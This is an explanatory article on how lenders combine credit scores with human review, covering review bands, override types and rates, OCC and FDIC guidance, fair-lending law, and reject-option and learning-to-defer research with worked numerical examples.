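# Human review and override logging in automated credit decisions

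## How a lender combines a credit score with human review

When a lender combines automated credit decisions with human review, software decides some loan applications and a person decides the rest. The software uses a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. On common scales, a higher score means a safer applicant. The lender sets a cutoff, and its rule is to approve applicants who score at or above it. If a person's final decision differs from what the score indicates, lenders and bank examiners call it an override.

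### From the form to the decision

Car lending in the United States is a convenient example because lenders use both software and people on the same product. In the working paper *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) traced the path of an application, drawing partly on the prospectuses that lenders issue when they sell bundles of loans to investors. About nine in ten American car loans start at a dealership. The buyer chooses a car, and the dealer's finance agent sends the application electronically to several lenders. The application contains the buyer's address, monthly income, rent or mortgage payment and Social Security number, plus the details of the car and the proposed terms.

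When a lender receives an application, it generally orders a report from one of the three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). If the applicant has enough credit history, the report comes with a FICO score, a general-purpose score whose classic version runs from 300 to 850. Lenders also use custom scores that outside scoring companies build for them.

In *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 manual chapter for examiners of credit card lending, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, explains how modelers build a credit score. They collect a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 good and 1,000 bad, along with about 750 refused applicants. Statistical analysis identifies the characteristics that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as past repayment, current debt or time with the same employer. The modelers assign points to each possible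 value of a characteristic, and the sum of an applicant's points is the score.

That sum only ranks borrowers. To learn what default rate a given score implies, the lender has to check it against its own accounts, and the result can differ a lot from the bureau's published odds. In the FDIC's example, the bureau's chart predicts that 1 in 20 borrowers at a certain score will turn out bad, but the bank is seeing 5 in 20. A lower cutoff brings in more borrowers and more losses, so managers set it according to the mix they will accept.

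Next, the software compares the application with the lender's limits. In car lending, these include limits on the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the car's value, the monthly payment relative to income, and the car's age and mileage. The comparison has three possible outcomes.

- Automatic approval, typically for applicants with a clean history, stable finances and a favorable deal.
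- Automatic refusal, for applications with bad marks on the credit record, heavy debts, a low score or a loan that is large for the car.
- Referral to a loan officer, whom car lenders call a credit analyst.

According to Khoei, an application goes to an analyst when its terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval or when its data are incomplete or inconsistent, for instance when the Social Security number and the address do not match. Referrals for data problems have little to do with risk, and the analyst may contact the dealer to sort the problem out. Analysts work from the application, the bureau report, the payment and debt ratios, the applicant's history with the lender and the lender's written guidelines, but they do not see all the factors behind the software's recommendation. They can approve an application on conditions, such as a co-applicant, a larger down payment or a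 cheaper car.

Lenders also use policy rules, which are easy to confuse with scores. In a score, strengths can make up for weaknesses, so an applicant who loses points for a short job history may regain them for a long record of repayment. A policy rule applies regardless of the applicant's other strengths. If a lender's rule is to refuse everyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, it will refuse an applicant with a recent bankruptcy even if their score is excellent. Nobody has overridden the score, since no person made the decision, but an auditor who sees only a high score and a refusal could easily think an officer did.

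### How much lenders decide without a person

The best recent official evidence comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the large banks of the euro area. For *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), ECB supervisors met 13 banks headquartered in nine countries. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring. The banks reported that their models support human decision-makers, except for small retail loans, where the decision is "often automated" (or "sometimes", elsewhere in the same slides). The ECB gave no percentage. The information was self-reported, and Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI's impact on banking*, the newsletter article that accompanied the slides, against generalizing from so small a sample to the whole sector.

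The ECB found that at some of these banks, "human in the loop" meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked, not that the employee would review it.

Khoei's data on American car loans are more concrete, because US securities rules require issuers of publicly sold loan bundles to report whether software or a person underwrote each loan. Between 2018 and 2022, Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software. Toyota, Honda and Ally used a mix of software and human underwriting. Nissan's finance arm underwrote more than half of its loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank used only people. The shares barely changed over those five years, even during the pandemic, so the differences look like settled choices by each lender rather than stages in a shared move toward automation. The data cover only loans that lenders made and then sold to investors,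 which leaves a large gap because automatic refusals are missing.

The same records show that lenders routed applications by score. At Nissan, the chance that software had underwritten a loan jumped by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance arm, it jumped by 20 points at 660 and by 24 points at 700. These jumps are far less than 100 points, as one would expect if the score is one of several factors that determine the route.

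### Two reasons to pass a decision upward

Escalation means passing a decision from the system to a loan officer, or from an officer to someone more senior. Lenders escalate either because they are uncertain about the decision or because its consequences are serious.

Take an invented lender with a cutoff of 650, which sends every score from 630 to 669 to an officer. That range is its review band. The FDIC used the term "cut-off bands" for the same device, and some lenders speak of a gray area. (The FDIC itself kept "gray area" for a lender that uses two scores at once, where an applicant passes one cutoff and fails the other.)

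Human review is most useful for scores within the band because new information is most likely to change the decision there. At 780, hardly anything an officer could plausibly learn would change the answer. At 652, the lender expects to gain little or nothing by approving, so one extra fact, such as a recent raise or a paid debt that the bureau still lists as unpaid, can tip the decision. This can be true even if the score is equally accurate at 652 and 780. How wide the band should be depends on the cost of a review and the costs of wrongly approving or declining an applicant.

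Decisions with serious consequences need a different trigger for review. Suppose a family applies to the same lender for a mortgage and scores 540. The score clearly indicates refusal, so it falls outside the review band and no one would review the file. Yet a wrong refusal could keep the family from buying a house. A lender that takes this risk seriously gives such refusals a senior review, however far the score is from the cutoff. In a senior review, someone with authority over the person or system that made the first decision checks it again.

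Even a score far from the cutoff can warrant review, because an error in the data may have put it there. The FDIC warned that an error in a credit report can shift a score substantially. For example, a stranger's unpaid debts, filed under the applicant's name, could lower a score from 700 to 540. Khoei describes a related problem that can arise even when the data are correct. A past bankruptcy stays on a credit report for seven to ten years and can hold the score down after the borrower's finances have recovered.

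Lenders also have less reason to look for wrongful refusals on their own initiative. A bad approval eventually shows up as a default, but a wrongful refusal leaves no repayment record. Modelers therefore have to guess how refused applicants would have behaved when they build the next scorecard.

There is some evidence that banks give more human review to decisions with greater consequences. The ECB listed, as an emerging practice, more human oversight for riskier or larger applications, more complex products and "higher-impact decisions". Singh and colleagues reported that banks aim for more human validation as risk rises. Neither source singled out refusals. A bank can read "risk" as risk to itself, and it would then review large approvals carefully but leave a family's refusal unreviewed.

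### The vocabulary of overrides

The examples in this table all belong to the invented lender with the cutoff of 650.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Review band | A range of scores around the cutoff in which a person decides | Every application that scores from 630 to 669 goes to a loan officer |
| Override | A final decision by a person that differs from what the score indicates | A senior reviewer approves the mortgage applicant who scored 540 |
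| High-side override | Refusing an applicant who scored at or above the cutoff | An officer refuses an applicant at 662 after learning that her employer has closed |
| Low-side override | Approving an applicant who scored below the cutoff | An officer approves an applicant at 641 who proves that he has paid off an old debt |
| Reason code | A standard label for why someone made a decision, for use in logs and in notices to applicants | "R07: income could not be verified" |
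| Override log | The record of each override: who decided, when, on what information and why | An entry with the officer's name, the date, the score of 641, the proof of payment and a reason code |
| Audit trail | All the records from which an auditor can reconstruct a decision, whether or not anyone overrode the score | The application, credit report, score and automatic approval of an applicant at 720 |

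An approval at 641 is a low-side override by the definitions above, because the score is below the cutoff. This seems odd, since 641 is inside the band where the lender asked the officer for a judgment. A lender that left decisions inside the band out of its count would report far fewer overrides without changing any decisions, so anyone comparing two lenders' override rates has to know whether each lender counts them.

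The FDIC told examiners to expect considerable caution with overrides wherever a scoring system predicts losses well. An override can help by bringing in information that the score leaves out. But frequent overrides amount to having no cutoff, and they make it hard to tell whether the score works. For example, if officers use low-side overrides to approve only those low scorers who have something else in their favor, that group will default less often than low scorers in general would, and the lender may conclude that its cutoff is too strict. A log at least lets an analyst separate those loans from the rest. The FDIC accepted that override rates may rise for a while for good business reasons, such as while a bank learns to trust a new scoring system.

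### Discrimination law

Discretion also gives officers room to treat people unequally. The main US law on the subject is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Regulation B implements. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and certain other factors. Disparate treatment means treating similar applicants differently because of such a trait. An officer would do this by approving a white applicant at 641 and refusing a Black applicant with the same score and an equivalent file because of race. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A minimum loan size could have this effect if it excluded many more applicants from one group than from another and served no real business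 need.

On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, published a final rule declaring that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes no liability for disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs sued in May. In their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and it took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will run into January 2027. Disparate treatment remains unlawful under the act, and it is the charge to which an individual officer's overrides most directly expose a lender.

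### Better decisions, answerable reviewers

Reviewing and logging credit decisions in this way relies on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that human review improves the decisions, and that a log makes reviewers accountable for them.

Evidence from car lending is mixed on whether people or algorithms make better credit decisions. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomized experiment in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones, which are the loans lenders tend to refer to people. Khoei compared loans just above and just below the score thresholds at Nissan and Volkswagen and found no significant difference between software and people before the pandemic. Afterwards, the automated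 loans defaulted more often relative to the others, because human underwriters had responded to the crisis by lending smaller amounts for shorter periods. Khoei's comparison covers only new cars, two lenders and borrowers with fairly high scores, so it cannot overturn the experiment, but it suggests that a reviewer's value depends on how closely current conditions resemble those in the data used to build the score.

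An override log is of limited use for accountability because it omits decisions that agree with the score. Suppose an officer approves one applicant at 641, citing a steady job, and refuses another at 641 whose job is just as steady. The log includes the approval and its reason code, but not the refusal, because the refusal agrees with the score. An auditor who wants to know why the two applicants were treated differently needs the full audit trail.

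## Choosing which applications a person should review

A lender can calculate where its review band should start and end from estimates of the profit on a good loan, the loss on a bad one, the cost of a review, and how often the reviewer approves good and bad applicants. The method comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a decision problem, with weights for errors, correct readings and "rejections", in which the machine gives no answer. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for rejecting and the trade-off between errors and rejections. Rejection in this sense means referring a case to someone else, not refusing an applicant.

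When there are two possible answers, Chow's rule refers a case to a person if both answers have a higher expected loss than a referral. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a referral 0.2. If the probability of "yes" is 90%, answering "yes" has an expected loss of 0.1, so the machine should answer. If the probability is 70%, the expected loss is 0.3, so the machine should refer the case. It should therefore refer every case where the probability of "yes" is between 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives this two-sided form of the rule.

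Credit managers had a similar idea before 1970. In *The Formulation of Credit Policy Models*, Mehta applied sequential decision methods to requests for trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods before collecting payment. Johnson and Stowe write in *Credit Investigation Policy and Management Planning* (1984) that he used decision trees to choose a policy for investigating customers.

### The band that is best for the lender

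A default usually costs a lender far more than it earns on a good loan, so a band centered on 50% would be of little use. Let p be the applicant's chance of default, g the profit if the applicant repays, L the loss on a default and c the cost of a review. The reviewer approves a share a of the good applicants and a share b of the bad ones. The expected values of the three options are:

- Approve automatically: (1 − p)g − pL
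- Refuse automatically: 0
- Review: a(1 − p)g − bpL − c

The lender should refer the application when review is worth more than either automatic decision. Some rearranging gives the two edges of the band:

- Review beats approval when p is above [(1 − a)g + c] / [(1 − a)g + (1 − b)L].
- Review beats refusal when p is below (ag − c) / (ag + bL).

In a hypothetical example, a repaid loan earns $600, a default loses $4,000 and a review costs $40. The reviewer approves 85% of good applicants and 50% of bad ones. The review band then runs from a default chance of 130/2,090, or about 6.2%, to 470/2,510, or about 18.7%. Without a reviewer, the lender would approve applicants up to a default chance of 13.0%, where expected profit reaches zero. This cutoff falls inside the band.

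Review adds the most value at that cutoff, where approving and refusing are both worth $0 and review is worth about $143. When the chance of default is 3%, approving is worth $462 and review is worth $395, because the reviewer costs $40 and turns away 15% of the good customers.

If the reviewer cannot tell good applicants from bad (a = b), the band disappears because no value of p makes review worthwhile. Review is then worth a times the value of approving everyone, minus c. If approving everyone would make money, review earns at most that amount before its $40 cost, so approving without review is better. If approving everyone would lose money, refusing without review is better.

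Reviewers must also be more than slightly better than chance. At the cutoff, review is worth (a − b)gL/(g + L) − c. With these costs, the reviewer's approval rate for good applicants must exceed the rate for bad ones by about 7.7 percentage points before any review pays. The example assumes a gap of 35 points. Only field trials can show whether real loan officers come close to that. They may not, since people did worse than an algorithm on risky and complex loans in the car-lending experiment.

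### Counting the applicant's loss

The calculation gives refusal a value of zero because it counts only the lender's money. A good applicant who is refused may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or may lose a job because they can't buy a car. Let H be the applicant's loss from a wrongful refusal. The value of refusing is then −(1 − p)H, and the value of review falls by (1 − a)(1 − p)H because the reviewer also refuses some good applicants. In the formulas for the edges, g + H replaces g.

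With H at $3,000, the band moves to between about 22.8% and 59.7% and does not overlap with the lender's own band. The table gives the expected value per application. Approving has the same value in both versions, and refusing is worth $0 when only the lender's money counts.

| Chance of default | Approve | Review, lender's money only | Best for the lender | Review, with applicant's loss | Refuse, with applicant's loss | Best for both together |
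|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $462 | $395 | Approve | −$42 | −$2,910 | Approve |
| 10% | $140 | $219 | Review | −$186 | −$2,700 | Approve |
| 20% | −$320 | −$32 | Refuse | −$392 | −$2,400 | Approve |
| 30% | −$780 | −$283 | Refuse | −$598 | −$2,100 | Review |
| 50% | −$1,700 | −$785 | Refuse | −$1,010 | −$1,500 | Review |
| 70% | −$2,620 | −$1,287 | Refuse | −$1,422 | −$900 | Refuse |

The lender's version counts the lender's profit, losses and staff time. The joint version also counts what good applicants lose when the lender refuses them, and it gives a dollar lost by an applicant the same weight as a dollar lost by the lender. Under the joint version, a person reviews many applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse automatically.

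Under the joint version, the lender loses money on the applicants between 13.0% and 22.8% whom it approves automatically, for example an average of $320 per loan at 20%. It also loses money on the reviews, because the reviewer still approves half of the bad applicants. A lender that wants only profit has no reason to adopt the joint version, so any such rule has to come from the law or from managers willing to bear the cost.

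The joint version still leaves out the harm to borrowers who default, who may lose the car and end up with a worse credit record. If that harm comes to $2,000, it adds to L, and the band becomes 16.4% to 49.8%. The edges of the band depend heavily on amounts that nobody knows well.

### Refusals with severe consequences

Reviewing an applicant whom the lender would otherwise refuse is worthwhile when a(1 − p)(g + H) is greater than bpL + c. At a default chance of 50%, this is true when H is more than about $1,850.

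Suppose two applicants have the same score and the same 50% chance of default. One wants a second car and would lose $500 if wrongly refused. The other needs a car to keep her job and would lose $3,000. By the joint calculation, the lender should refuse the first automatically and send the second to a reviewer. A review band around the cutoff cannot separate them because their scores are the same. Widening the band to include applicants with a 50% chance of default would send the second applicant to review, along with many others who have little at stake.

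A rule for severe refusals therefore has to be based directly on the consequences of refusal. Lenders rarely know H for an individual, but they know the type of loan and can ask whether it is for the applicant's main home or only car.

A lender can adopt this part of the rule without the loss-making automatic approvals by keeping its own cutoff and adding a senior review for severe refusals. The cost depends mostly on how good the senior reviewers are. If a senior reviewer costs $100 per file and approves 85% of good applicants but only 10% of bad ones, review becomes profitable for the lender itself when the probability of default is between 5.1% and 45.1%.

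### Referring cases to a particular reviewer

The simple form of Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that fixed penalty with the reviewer's expected error on each case. They called the method learning to defer, and proved that the older rule is the special case in which the reviewer's error is constant. Their example is a model that does badly on a type of skin cancer without pigment. The older rule would refer those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor does even worse, the model should decide.

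*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) defines the loss from deferring as the expert's error plus a penalty. The loan calculation has the same structure, where a and b describe the errors and c is the penalty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gives a way to train the predictor and the referral rule from samples of the expert's decisions.

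For a lender, a and b can therefore differ by type of file. An officer may be good at reading the accounts of self-employed applicants but no better than chance with recent graduates. The lender should then use a wide band for the self-employed and none for the graduates.

Madras and colleagues also suggested referring fewer cases from a group to a reviewer who is biased against it. This kind of adaptation improved accuracy and fairness in their experiments, which used simulated reviewers. A US lender that used race to decide which files an officer sees would risk a claim of disparate treatment, so replacing a biased officer would be simpler.

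All this assumes that a reviewer's accuracy does not depend on which files arrive, but Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Too Much of the Same* that it does. They first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods referred about 10% of all images, they referred 38% to 48% of the rarer class. They then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy pictures each into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People whose set was mostly one class were less accurate on that class. A tentative explanation is that they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up.

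Defaulters are usually the rarer class in lending, so the files referred to an officer could well include a much larger share of them than the applicant pool does. An officer who expects a balanced mix might start approving weak files. This is speculation based on galaxy pictures, but a lender that measured a and b on a random sample of applications should measure them again on the files it refers.

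### When there are too few reviewers

The $40 cost of a review also changes with the workload, because a file sent to a busy officer delays all the files behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that the cost of a referral depends on the queue when review capacity is limited.

A lender that cannot estimate what a delay costs can base the number of referrals on how many reviews its staff can complete. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the best rule has the same form whether one sets a cost for each referral or fixes the share of cases to decide automatically. A lender with time for 200 reviews a day can therefore choose the 200 applications where review helps most.

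*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for the related problem of deciding, on a limited budget, when to show a decision-maker extra information. The best policy shows it in the cases where it is expected to improve decisions most, and never where it would make them worse.

In the loan example, suppose officers are so busy that each review has to gain at least $80 beyond its own cost. The lender's band then shrinks from 6.2%–18.7% to 10.0%–15.5%. Under the joint version, which also counts applicants' losses, the gain from review peaks at $623 rather than $143, at a default chance of 47%. A lender that used the joint version would give its scarce reviews to people whom its own rule refuses outright.

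### When the score is wrong

The rule needs an accurate probability of default, not just a ranking of applicants by risk. In an FDIC example, a bureau chart predicted 5% bad borrowers where the bank was seeing 25%. With the loan figures above, a lender that relied on the chart would approve all these applicants automatically, because 5% is below the review band, and would lose an average of $550 on each.

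Reviewing only the applications that score near the cutoff also misses unfamiliar applicants. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the model cannot separate the outcomes reliably, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model might estimate a 3% chance of default for a recent immigrant with an unusual work history, even though its training data included nobody like her. That estimate is far from the cutoff but may be worthless. Lenders need a separate test to identify unfamiliar applications, whatever their score.

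The estimates are hardest to check for refused applicants, who leave no repayment record with the lender. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson followed refused mortgage applicants through their credit reports, using defaults on credit cards, car loans and home-equity lines in place of the missing mortgage outcomes. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan product on their reports.

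Randomized audits are another option. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a system for fraud teams in which software decides only where completed random audits support automation, and analysts decide the other cases. A lender could similarly approve a small random sample of applicants whom the software or the reviewer would refuse, which would give it direct evidence on *a*, the share of good applicants whom the reviewer approves. This evidence is expensive because the example loan loses an average of $780 when the chance of default is 30%.

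### Applicants with thin credit files

Even a well-calibrated score can send some groups to review far more often than others. A model has less information about applicants with thin credit files, meaning little borrowing history, so its estimates for them tend to stay near the average.

In an invented example, two groups of 100 applicants each include 10 future defaulters. In the group with long credit histories, the score separates 80 people with a 2.5% chance of default from 20 with a 40% chance. The lender automatically approves the 80 and refuses the 20. In the group with thin files, the score cannot separate anyone, so all 100 get an estimate of 10%. That estimate falls inside the lender's review band, so they all wait for an officer while the first group gets instant answers, even though both groups repay equally well and the estimates are correct.

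*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) examines this problem under UK law. It compares two ways of handling uncertain predictions when a person makes the final decision. "Selective abstention" hides the prediction, so the person decides unaided. "Selective friction" shows the prediction with a yellow warning flag.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention creates two tracks. Applicants from under-represented groups would more often be put on the slower one, where the outcome depends more on the individual officer. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. They think a lender would struggle to justify abstention when it could recalibrate the model, set different thresholds for different groups or use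 flags instead. They consider flags legally safer because all applicants stay in the same process and the officer still sees the prediction.

The paper makes a legal argument and contains no experiment. Its authors accept that flags could make decisions worse, especially if officers treat a flag as a reason to refuse members of a protected group whom the model rated as low risk. They cite a finding that most "lender overrides" are no better than random or favor people who are already advantaged, but that finding comes from a study of bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. Always showing the prediction may not be best either. On benchmark datasets, Giacchetta and colleagues got better results by showing extra information selectively than by showing it always or never. The European Commission has run an experiment on how overseers respond to biased advice.

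Their measure of uncertainty is also poorly suited to lending. It is highest when the probability of default is 50%, but the example lender refuses applicants above 13%. The measure would therefore flag an applicant with a 50% chance of default as maximally uncertain, even though the lender would clearly refuse them.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had earlier found almost the reverse problem, that a group can suffer because too few of the model's mistakes reach a person. They tested models on five sets of images and text, none of them about credit, and let the models decline their least confident predictions. Average accuracy rose on all five, but the gains often went to groups for which the models were already accurate. On one language task, when the model decided half the cases instead of all of them, its accuracy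 rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell for the worst-off group. The models had made many confident mistakes about these groups, and a referral rule based on confidence does not send such mistakes to a person. Training the models to be about equally accurate across groups before they declined any cases reduced the problem considerably.

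A lender could have both problems, with some thin-file applicants stuck in the review queue and others refused automatically because of a confident but wrong prediction. Counting referrals by group would reveal only the first problem. To find the wrong refusals, an auditor also needs the automatic decisions and their later outcomes. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that logs record how uncertain the prediction was, whether the system hid or flagged it, and whether and why the reviewer agreed.

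## How US bank examiners counted overrides from 1997 to 2026

From 1997 to 2026, US national banks had written guidance on counting and tracking overrides from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises and examines them. The OCC issued *Credit Scoring Models* (Bulletin 97-24) in 1997, after its examiners had found banks misusing credit scores over several months. Some banks applied a model to products or regions for which nobody had tested it. Others had staff who could not monitor a model properly, or allowed "excessive overrides." An appendix explained what the OCC wanted banks to do instead.

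### Reasons and limits

The appendix sorts overrides by the reason behind them:

- A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain kinds of applications.
- An informational override rests on facts that the model does not use. The OCC's examples are an applicant with large deposits at the bank and an applicant with sufficient collateral.
- An intuitive override rests on "gut feeling."

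The policy category would cover automated refusals as well as officers' decisions, such as when software rejects a high scorer under a fixed rule against recent bankruptcies. A bank with many such rules could report a high override rate even if its officers rarely departed from the score. An auditor who wants to judge the officers should therefore exclude policy overrides.

The OCC did not set a maximum override rate. It told each bank to set its own and to monitor overrides closely, because they could reveal that the model was missing an important factor. A bank that bought its model could start from the level in the vendor's manual. The OCC accepted that a reasonable level depends on the product and on whether the score determines the decision or only informs an officer's judgment.

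### The two rates and the review band

Vendors broadly agreed on what high-side and low-side overrides were, but they calculated the rates in different ways. The OCC recommended these formulas:

- High-side override rate = refusals above the cutoff ÷ applicants above the cutoff
- Low-side override rate = approvals below the cutoff ÷ applicants below the cutoff

Overrides are harder to count when a bank uses a review band, a range of scores, instead of a single cutoff. Banks with review bands commonly counted only refusals above the band and approvals below it, which left out every decision inside the band. The OCC called this practice inappropriate and told banks to use the band's upper score as the cutoff.

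The OCC illustrated the point with a band of 190 to 210 but gave no applicant numbers. Suppose a bank with that band receives 10,000 applications and treats a score of 210 as above the band.

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 or more | 6,000 | 5,820 | 180 |
| In the band | 1,500 | 600 | 900 |
| Below 190 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,450 |

The high-side rate is 180/6,000, or 3%, whether or not the bank counts the band. If the bank leaves the band out, its low-side rate is 50/2,500, or 2%. Under the OCC's method, the 600 approvals in the band also count as low-side overrides, so the low-side rate is 650/4,000, or 16.25%.

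Excluding applicants in the band also lets a bank lower its override rate by widening the band. Suppose it moves the lower edge from 190 to 180, and 500 applicants scored from 180 to 189, of whom 30 were approved. The low-side rate outside the band falls from 2% to 20/2,000, or 1%, even though no decision changes, while the OCC's figure stays at 16.25%.

The OCC wanted banks to examine decisions in the band because those decisions help show how well the score assesses marginal applicants. It did not explain why it preferred to measure overrides from the upper edge. Measuring from the lower edge, 190, would make the 900 refusals in the band high-side overrides, giving a high-side rate of 14.4%, and leave the low-side rate at 2%. One advantage of the upper edge is that the overrides in the band are approvals, so the bank can study how those borrowers repay.

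The OCC's rate also doesn't distinguish decisions that a bank asks its analysts to make from approvals against its instructions. Of the 650 low-side overrides, 600 are decisions that the bank asked its analysts to make. A bank with no band, whose officers approved 650 applicants below 210 against instructions, would report the same 16.25%. Reporting the approval rate inside the band (40%) separately from the override rate below it (2%) would be more informative.

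The method also works poorly when a lender has a cutoff inside its band. Under its own rule, the invented lender with a cutoff of 650 and a band of 630 to 669 would approve an applicant who scored 662. The method counts that approval as a low-side override because 662 is below the top of the band.

Both versions of the low-side rate depend on who applies. If an advertising campaign brought in another 2,500 applicants scoring below 190 and the bank refused them all, the OCC's rate would fall from 16.25% to 10%, although the officers had not changed their behavior.

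### Discrimination and the "10% rule"

Overrides also mattered to examiners looking for discrimination. The OCC reasoned that if the score alone decides, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, so different outcomes are not disparate treatment. A bank that permits overrides cannot rely on that simple defense.

Examiners could start with applicants in a comparison group, such as white applicants, whom officers had approved despite failing scores, and check whether the bank had refused minority applicants with similar scores who were as well qualified. They could also start with minority applicants whom officers had refused despite passing scores, and compare them with approved white applicants. The OCC told banks to set clear rules on who could override a score and when. Officers' overrides were at issue in the race discrimination case against Deposit Guaranty National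 Bank.

Bankers came to believe that examiners used a numerical threshold. In December 1999, a reader asked the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) whether an override rate above 10% would lead examiners to look for discrimination. The editors replied that this was "more or less right" and that, by "word on the street," examiners at the OCC at least were using the figure. They added that it was not in the written examination procedures and could change at any time. The 1997 bulletin contains no such number either, so the 10% rule is best treated as industry hearsay.

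The limit would also have been hard to apply, because the newsletter did not give a denominator. By the OCC's count, the bank in the example has 830 overrides, or 8.3% of its applicants, which is under the limit, but its low-side rate of 16.25% is over it. Dividing the low-side overrides by the bank's 6,470 approved loans, as a manager interested in the loan portfolio might, gives 10.05%.

The newsletter's practical advice is sounder. It suggested that a bank start an internal audit once overrides reached 5% or even less, and look for patterns by branch and officer. A bank-wide rate of 5% could hide one officer who overrides a third of the scores they handle.

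### Whether the overrides worked

The OCC asked for a special tracking report that listed all overrides by reason. Managers were to use it to check that overrides followed the bank's policy and to track how the resulting loans performed. It can take 18 to 24 months for a bank to know how good its new borrowers are. The OCC also recommended a log of events that might affect lending, such as a change of strategy, but many banks did not keep one. Without this log, an analyst who sees overrides jump in March may not know that the bank launched a new product in February.

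An invented report on the bank's 650 low-side overrides might look like this after two years.

| Reason | Loans | Gone bad | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Informational | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Intuitive | 150 | 27 | 18% |
| All | 650 | 49 | 7.5% |

Suppose that 5% of the loans just above the cutoff went bad. The overall rate of 7.5% for overrides looks only slightly worse, but the intuitive overrides did far worse than that and the informational ones did better. The OCC wanted banks to phase out overrides that had not proved effective, so this bank should stop its officers from approving loans on intuition.

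The report cannot do the same for the 180 high-side overrides, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, on all kinds of models, from credit scores to derivatives pricing. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and the copy posted by the FDIC (2024) includes a paragraph on overrides. The agencies wrote that overrides occur with virtually any model and indicate that it has limitations or is not performing as intended. They advised banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides perform. They added that a model often needs revision or redevelopment if the override rate is high or if overriding "consistently improves model performance."

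The 1997 appendix had already told banks to watch override levels for signs that the score was missing factors. The 2011 guidance also made successful overrides a reason to question the model. In the invented report, the informational overrides performed better than the loans just above the cutoff. If officers approved most of them because the applicants had large deposits, the bank's modelers should test whether deposits belong in the score. If so, adding deposits would give officers fewer reasons to override it.

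The agencies probably wrote "often" because some good overrides will never become part of a model. For example, an officer who learns that an applicant is about to start a better job has useful information, but the bank may see too few such cases to assign points to them.

A low override rate does not prove that a model is sound, either. The agencies warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. Their warning was about business managers, but it could also apply to loan officers. An officer who earns a bonus on each loan has a reason to contest refusals but not approvals. A low rate of high-side overrides at such a bank would be weak evidence that the score approves the right people.

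### Tasche's upper bound

Neither the 1997 bulletin nor the 2011 guidance explained how to calculate how many overrides are too many. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, proposed a method for loans to companies. He worked at the UK's Financial Services Authority but wrote in a personal capacity.

In corporate lending, a model typically proposes a grade for each borrower and an expert confirms or changes it. Tasche's override rate is the number of changed grades divided by all grades. If an override is a correction, the ideal rate equals the share of grades that are wrong. Nobody can observe that share directly, because a well-rated company may default through bad luck. Tasche therefore estimated it in three steps:

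1. Merge the grades into two groups, "safe" and "risky."
2. Treat "safe" as a prediction that the borrower will survive the year and "risky" as a prediction of default.
3. Calculate how often those predictions would be wrong. Tasche called this the natural error rate.

To draw the line between the groups, he minimized the expected cost of mistakes and gave more weight to whichever outcome is rarer. With his weights, a borrower counts as risky when its chance of default is above the average for the whole portfolio. If p is that average, the natural error rate is:

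p × (share of defaulters rated safe) + (1 − p) × (share of survivors rated risky)

The result depends on how well the model separates defaulters from survivors. A common measure is the accuracy ratio, AR. Pick one survivor and one defaulter at random: AR is the chance that the survivor has the higher score minus the chance that the defaulter does. It is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then:

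Natural error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹((AR + 1)/2) / √2)

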